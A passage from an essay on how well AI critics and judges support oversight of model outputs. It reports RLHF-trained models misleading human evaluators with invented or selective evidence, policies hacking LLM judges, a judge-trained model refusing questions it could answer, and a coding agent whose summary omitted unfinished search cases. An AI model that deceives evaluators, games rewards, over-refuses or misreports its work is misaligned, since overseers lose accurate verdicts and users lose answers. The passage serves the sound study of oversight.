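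Such mistakes matter even more when errors are rare. Suppose that experts find 40 of the 50 errors in 5,000 outputs. One critic flags 30 of those 40 and also the ten that the experts missed. It has raised no false alarms, but its flag precision against the key is 75%. Another critic flags the same 30 and nothing else, so its flag precision is 100%. Both have a measured catch rate of 75%, though their true rates are 80% and 60%. The worse critic therefore gets the better score. Experts could avoid this by rechecking every flag that contradicts their labels, but errors that neither the experts nor the critic noticed would still count as sound.

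Researchers sometimes use a model's labels to fill gaps in an answer key. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of evaluation in self-improving agents, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

Another approach is to correct for the judge's known mistakes, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does by including the judge's error rates in the calculation. In the simplest correction of this kind, the estimated share of flawed outputs is

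$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{C - F}$$

When errors are rare, a small mistake in F, the share of correct outputs that the critic flags, can greatly change the estimated error rate. The critic that raised 529 flags marked 10.6% of the outputs, which implies an error rate of 1% if F is 10%. If F is 10.6%, the same flags are consistent with no errors.

### How much expert work a judge can save

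*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how far an automatic judge can replace experts in estimating how often a model is right. In the methods it studies, the judge scores many outputs, and experts score a small random sample of them. The estimate takes the judge's average score and adds the average of the experts' scores minus the judge's on the sample. This removes the judge's bias, but the experts' sample limits how precise the correction can be.

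The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible weighting, the experts' labels are worth at most this many times their number:

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of two, for example from 5,000 to 2,500. The reason is clearest when errors are rare. If the model is wrong once in 100 answers and the judge is wrong at least that often, the experts have at least as many of the judge's mistakes to measure as they would have had model errors to count without the judge.

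As a policy improves, many critics will fall below this limit without getting any worse. A critic with a catch rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 10% does so once the policy is right more than 87% of the time. Critics lose their lead in the same way in Pandit and colleagues' comparison of verifying with solving.

The actual saving can be far below the limit. If 1% of answers are wrong, the same critic would reduce the number of expert labels needed from 5,000 to only about 4,800. Lowering its false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce that to about 3,100.

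Dorner and colleagues also estimated the saving in practice, using 2024 models on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on ratings of chatbot answers. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the factor slightly, but it still stayed below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

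The limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than the task, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of four. The result also concerns only the model's average score. A critic may still point to an error that a person can confirm, even if an overseer can't use it to determine how many errors remain.

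## What this means for oversight that relies on critiques

Overseers use critiques to guide human raters, filter outputs and train policies. Which of a critic's mistakes matter most depends on the use.

### Which mistakes matter for which use

When critiques go to a human rater, flags in the wrong place do the most harm, because a rater who finds nothing wrong with the flagged step may approve a flawed answer. If the critic misses an error, a rater who keeps reading carefully is no worse off than without a critic, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to dismiss. This ranking of harms changes when errors are so rare that raters stop reading the flags, or when raters only skim unflagged answers and so overlook errors they would have found on their own.

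When the critic filters outputs, nobody reads its explanations, so it hardly matters whether it locates errors correctly. Missed errors do the most harm because they go straight to the user. False alarms do little harm as long as the policy can write another answer. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the policy has to write about 11 sound answers for every 10 that get through. False alarms do more harm if the critic keeps rejecting the same kind of sound answer, because users then never see it.

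When a critic supplies a training signal, its mistakes become part of the policy's behaviour, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, explains. Missing an error is probably the worst mistake, because the policy gets rewarded for making that error. A false alarm teaches the policy to avoid something sound. Both do more damage when they follow a pattern the policy can learn than when they are random. Marking an error in the wrong place matters mainly if the reward goes to single steps or the policy uses the critique to revise its work.

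### How training shifts errors toward those the critic misses

Training a policy only on the answers that a critic accepts can lower the critic's catch rate in a single round. Further rounds can also lower the policy's accuracy. Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers are right, 60% contain plain errors and 10% contain persuasive ones. The critic accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of those with plain errors and 90% of those with persuasive errors. In each round of training, the developer discards the rejected answers and trains the policy to reproduce the mixture that remains. With these invented figures, training goes as follows:

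| Rounds of training | Right answers | Plain errors | Persuasive errors | Answers the critic accepts | Critic's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 45% | 70% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 20% | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 66% | 2% | 32% | 82% | 14% |
| 10 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 85% | 10% |

In the first three rounds, training with the critic more than doubles the share of right answers because the plain errors almost disappear. But the critic then catches only 14% of the remaining errors, so it is of little use for checking the policy it helped to train. With more training, accuracy falls because the critic accepts persuasive errors slightly more often than right answers. If it accepted both equally often, accuracy would level off at 75%, but the catch rate would still end at 10%.

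The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number will think the model is steadily improving. But the reward is rising while performance on the intended task declines, a pattern that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls the signature of reward hacking.

The same effect can occur with human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, with the option of running it.

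Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of its answers rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment with passages, and by 18 points on programs. The trained models invented evidence or picked only the evidence that suited their answer, and their programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

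These models are long outdated, and the evaluators had little time. In the programming task, the reward depended on each problem's two easiest tests, which the team chose to imitate how the evaluators checked programs, so the experiment rewarded passing simple checks more or less by design. The results on passages are harder to dismiss, because approval also rose when the reward came from ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, even though the answers did not improve.

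Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar test with language models as judges. The policies were small Qwen models that solved school mathematics problems. A fixed judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the policy's reward was the judge's confidence that the result was right. At the start, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows results for the smallest policy, a half-billion-parameter model, over 150 training steps. The catch rates come from the published false-positive rates, and the later ones are averages over the last 50 steps.

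| Judge | Policy's accuracy on new problems | Share of those answers the judge accepts | Judge's catch rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 55% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 74% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 84% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 72% → 24% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 73% → 11% |

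The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a wrong solution in which a policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

This policy didn't clearly improve even when Wang rewarded it for matching the answer key, so the judges may not be the reason for its lack of progress. But its accuracy collapsed when the weakest judge supplied the reward, which didn't happen with the key. A policy three times as large gained about 5 percentage points with the key and had no detectable gain with any judge.

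Among the Qwen judges, larger ones kept more of their catch rate. But size alone doesn't determine how much a judge loses, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 37% and 85% of their initial catch rates. Wang also couldn't separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the policy, so it's unclear whether a matched critic would keep more of its catch rate if both models improved together.

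False alarms can also do lasting damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned nothing. The judges were lenient at first, so the researchers made them stricter to teach the models to abstain.

After training with one strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously known of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. None of the questions used to measure this were in the training set. The 750 training questions included only 12 about such capitals that the model answered correctly, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. To confirm the cause, the researchers set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand in a less strict setting. The model refused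 to name 5% of the capitals it had known when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all were rejected.

The model could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Overall accuracy and the abstention rate didn't reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges were uncertain in the same way.

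In this study, missed errors spread much less than false alarms. The models repeated wrong answers that a judge had rewarded, but mostly on the same questions, with about 9% of the effect carrying over to new ones. In Wang's experiment, the judges' weaknesses clearly affected answers to new problems. The tasks may explain the difference, since a wrong capital answers only one question, while a fluent style that hides a faulty sum works on any problem. Yue and Vance found that a preference for a certain form of answer, such as a long one, also spreads to new questions. Wang also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Yue and Vance kept.

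The judges in all three experiments gave only verdicts or degrees of confidence. A critic might be harder for a policy to exploit if it has to name an error and someone checks its claims. But this check would mainly remove false alarms, since there is no claim to check when the critic misses an error.

### Whether a critic can help without keeping up

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic can be useful even if it is much weaker than the model it reviews. In their view, it doesn't need to solve the problem or judge the answer, only to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading. They had Qwen3-1.7B review Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 competition problems. The smaller model could solve only 40% of the problems itself, but revising with its critiques raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.67% to 75.00%.

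That is 45 problems instead of 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger model also used extra computation because it worked on each problem twice. The study didn't have the model revise its answers without a critique for comparison, so we can't tell how much the critic contributed.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that a second attempt alone can explain much of the gain on some tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in an instruction-following test, then revised all 16 using the same critique. Where possible, the researchers chose a critique that had led the model to spoil a correct answer. At least one revised answer was still right on 88.0% of the prompts, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. But on graduate-level science questions, the bad critiques eliminated the gain. At least one answer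 was right on 83.3% of those questions with bad critiques, 83.8% without revision and 90.4% with ordinary critiques.

Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques to train the stronger model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. But they kept only critiques that seemed relevant and useful and were followed by a correct revised answer. Someone therefore had to know the correct answers, and an overseer often doesn't know them on the tasks where help is most needed. The benefit for reasoning was also unstable. On 121 science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

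Critiques can also interrupt work that was going well. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic for coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks by editing files and running commands. The critic reviews the agent's work every few turns and after notable events, such as a series of failed commands. It can stay silent or write a note that describes one problem, cites the evidence for it and specifies how to tell when the agent has solved it. Before the agent sees the note, a separate call to the critic model checks whether the evidence supports it.

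With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the agent Qwen3.8-27B solved 73.8% of a set of command-line tasks, up from 65.9%, and 41.3% of a set of long software projects, up from 32.4%. When the team removed the audit and a similar check on whether problems had been solved, the gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 percentage points on the command-line tasks and from 8.9 to 4.5 on the software projects.

With critiques, the stronger agents in the study benefited more often on tasks they had never solved alone, but they also failed more often on tasks they had always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on advice more readily, whether it is good or bad. A better agent also has fewer failures for the critic to fix and more successes for it to spoil. If the critic fixes 20% of failures and spoils 5% of successes, it adds 7.5 percentage points to the success rate of an agent that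 solves half of its tasks alone. It adds nothing for an agent that solves 80% and subtracts 2.5 points for one that solves 90%. So as the agent improves, the critic has to become more selective about when to offer critiques.

A critic didn't always have to be stronger than the agent to help, though. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points on the long software projects by critiquing their own work. The much weaker Qwen3.5-9B solved none of those projects with any critic. On the other two sets of tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own critiques but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The agents without critics didn't get the same amount of extra computation, so part of these gains may come from that computation rather than the critiques.

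A weaker critic can therefore improve a policy's answers if the policy or an audit rejects most of the bad advice. The critic may still not be good enough to decide whether to approve those answers.

### Errors that only an independent check exposed

Recent accounts of AI-assisted research describe errors that people missed when reading and found only by other means. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes about two months of work with Anthropic's Claude, which supplied the ideas, proofs and programs while Padhi chose the problems, ran the programs and decided how to check the results. The paper lists a sample of the errors they found. They caught each of these by comparison with something known independently rather than by inspection.

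In one case, a mistake in a program corrupted a sequence of numbers from about the 104th term on. The early terms were correct, so checking a few of them did not reveal the mistake. In another case, Claude proposed a pattern that held for the first five values and failed at the sixth. Padhi's mathematical training was a single university course, so a specialist might have found some of the errors by reading. The list also can't include errors that no comparison exposed.

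An independent check of the final result can miss errors in the work that led to it. In *Coding Agents for Coding Theory*, Yeung (2026) used an AI agent to search for large sets of six-letter strings over a four-letter alphabet, such as labels for DNA samples, in which any two strings are at least three edits apart. Separate programs confirmed that the sets were valid, and the largest had 120 strings, compared with a published record of 114.

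But the agent had also reported that a search of all the relevant kinds of symmetry had found nothing larger than 112. The search had skipped many kinds, and the solver had stopped early on others. The results file recorded which cases were unfinished, but the agent didn't mention this in its summary, and the project lost three weeks because of the mistake. A simple comparison of the results would have exposed the mistake, because three mathematically equivalent cases had results of 100, 92 and 8.

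A program can quickly confirm that 120 strings are far enough apart, but confirming that no larger set exists is usually much harder. Yeung concludes that people should regularly recheck negative results and record unproven ones as unknown. These remedies seem sensible, though Yeung hasn't tested them.

Economic theory has fewer mechanical checks. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude propose results about a way to discourage grade inflation and had OpenAI's Codex try to refute them. Codex exposed three false claims that Koren had initially believed. It refuted one with a counterexample and showed by calculation that a payment scheme that was supposed to balance its budget could not. It also raised many false alarms, so Koren had to check the algebra behind every objection.

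Koren also had Claude work alone, with no second model and no numerical check. The paper it produced this way was the most polished and the least verified. The comparison covers only one problem, and Koren presents the resulting theory as unverified. Still, the counterexample is strong evidence even from an unreliable critic, because anyone can check it.

How much an overseer can do without a critic's judgment depends on the work:

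| Work | Independent check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Running tests | Behaviour on inputs that the tests omit |
| Mathematics in a formal language | A program that checks every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Formulas and calculations | Comparison with known values | Cases beyond the known values |
| Search for an object with certain properties | Testing the object directly | Whether a better one exists |
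| Economic theory | Simulations and counterexamples | Claims that nobody has simulated, and whether the assumptions make economic sense |
| Forecasts and policy advice | Usually none until the events happen | Most of the reasoning |

### What each view would have an overseer do

Someone who expects critics to keep up would pair each new policy with a critic built from the same model or an equally strong one, and give the critic enough time to reason and access to the same tools. The critic would have to locate errors so that people could confirm them. This approach would mainly require computation and repeated training, and probably a second critic from another model family, because a matched critic is likely to share some of the policy's blind spots.

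To justify this approach, a developer needs evidence that the matched critic's catch rate on the policy's natural errors holds steady over several generations. The measurements should include policies that have trained against the critic, since Wang's judges looked much better before policies trained against them than after. A critic's larger size isn't sufficient evidence, because Wang's judges of similar size performed very differently.

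An overseer who expects critics to fall behind would limit their reliance on critiques. They would look more closely at flagged answers but never approve an answer because it had no flags. They would give the model under review more freedom where independent checks exist and keep experts involved elsewhere. They would not use the same critic for training and final review, because training may have taught the model to make exactly the errors that critic misses. A separate critic would help only if it missed different errors.

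Developers don't always need a critic. Yue and Vance also rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on and for abstaining where they disagreed. The model learned when to abstain about as well as it did when trained with the answer key, and it still named about nine in ten of the former capitals it knew. But this method can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

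Limiting reliance takes expert time and means giving up some work that the policy could have done well. To decide how strict to be, the overseer needs to know how many errors get through and how serious they are. Experts can estimate both by checking a random sample of approved outputs. If they check 300 and find no errors, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are flawed. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no errors found. These figures assume that experts recognize every error they see. Even a 0.1% error rate may be too high if a single error could be a backdoor.

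Someone who thinks the outcome depends on the arrangement would keep retraining and testing the critic. People would confirm errors in the current policy's work, use some of them to retrain the critic and set others aside for testing. They would report results separately for different kinds of task, since averages hid the lost capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment. During training, they would regularly compare the critic's acceptance rate with the policy's accuracy on a sample graded by experts or an independent check. If acceptance rose and accuracy didn't, they would pause training to repair the critic.

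This approach requires the most new labels over time, because each generation of the policy model needs a new set of confirmed errors, and these become harder to collect as errors become rare. The developer also needs evidence that retraining restores the critic's catch rate on errors kept out of training, and that people can still confirm the errors the critic locates. If neither people nor an independent check can confirm them, the developer has no reliable labels for retraining the critic and would have to limit its reliance on it.
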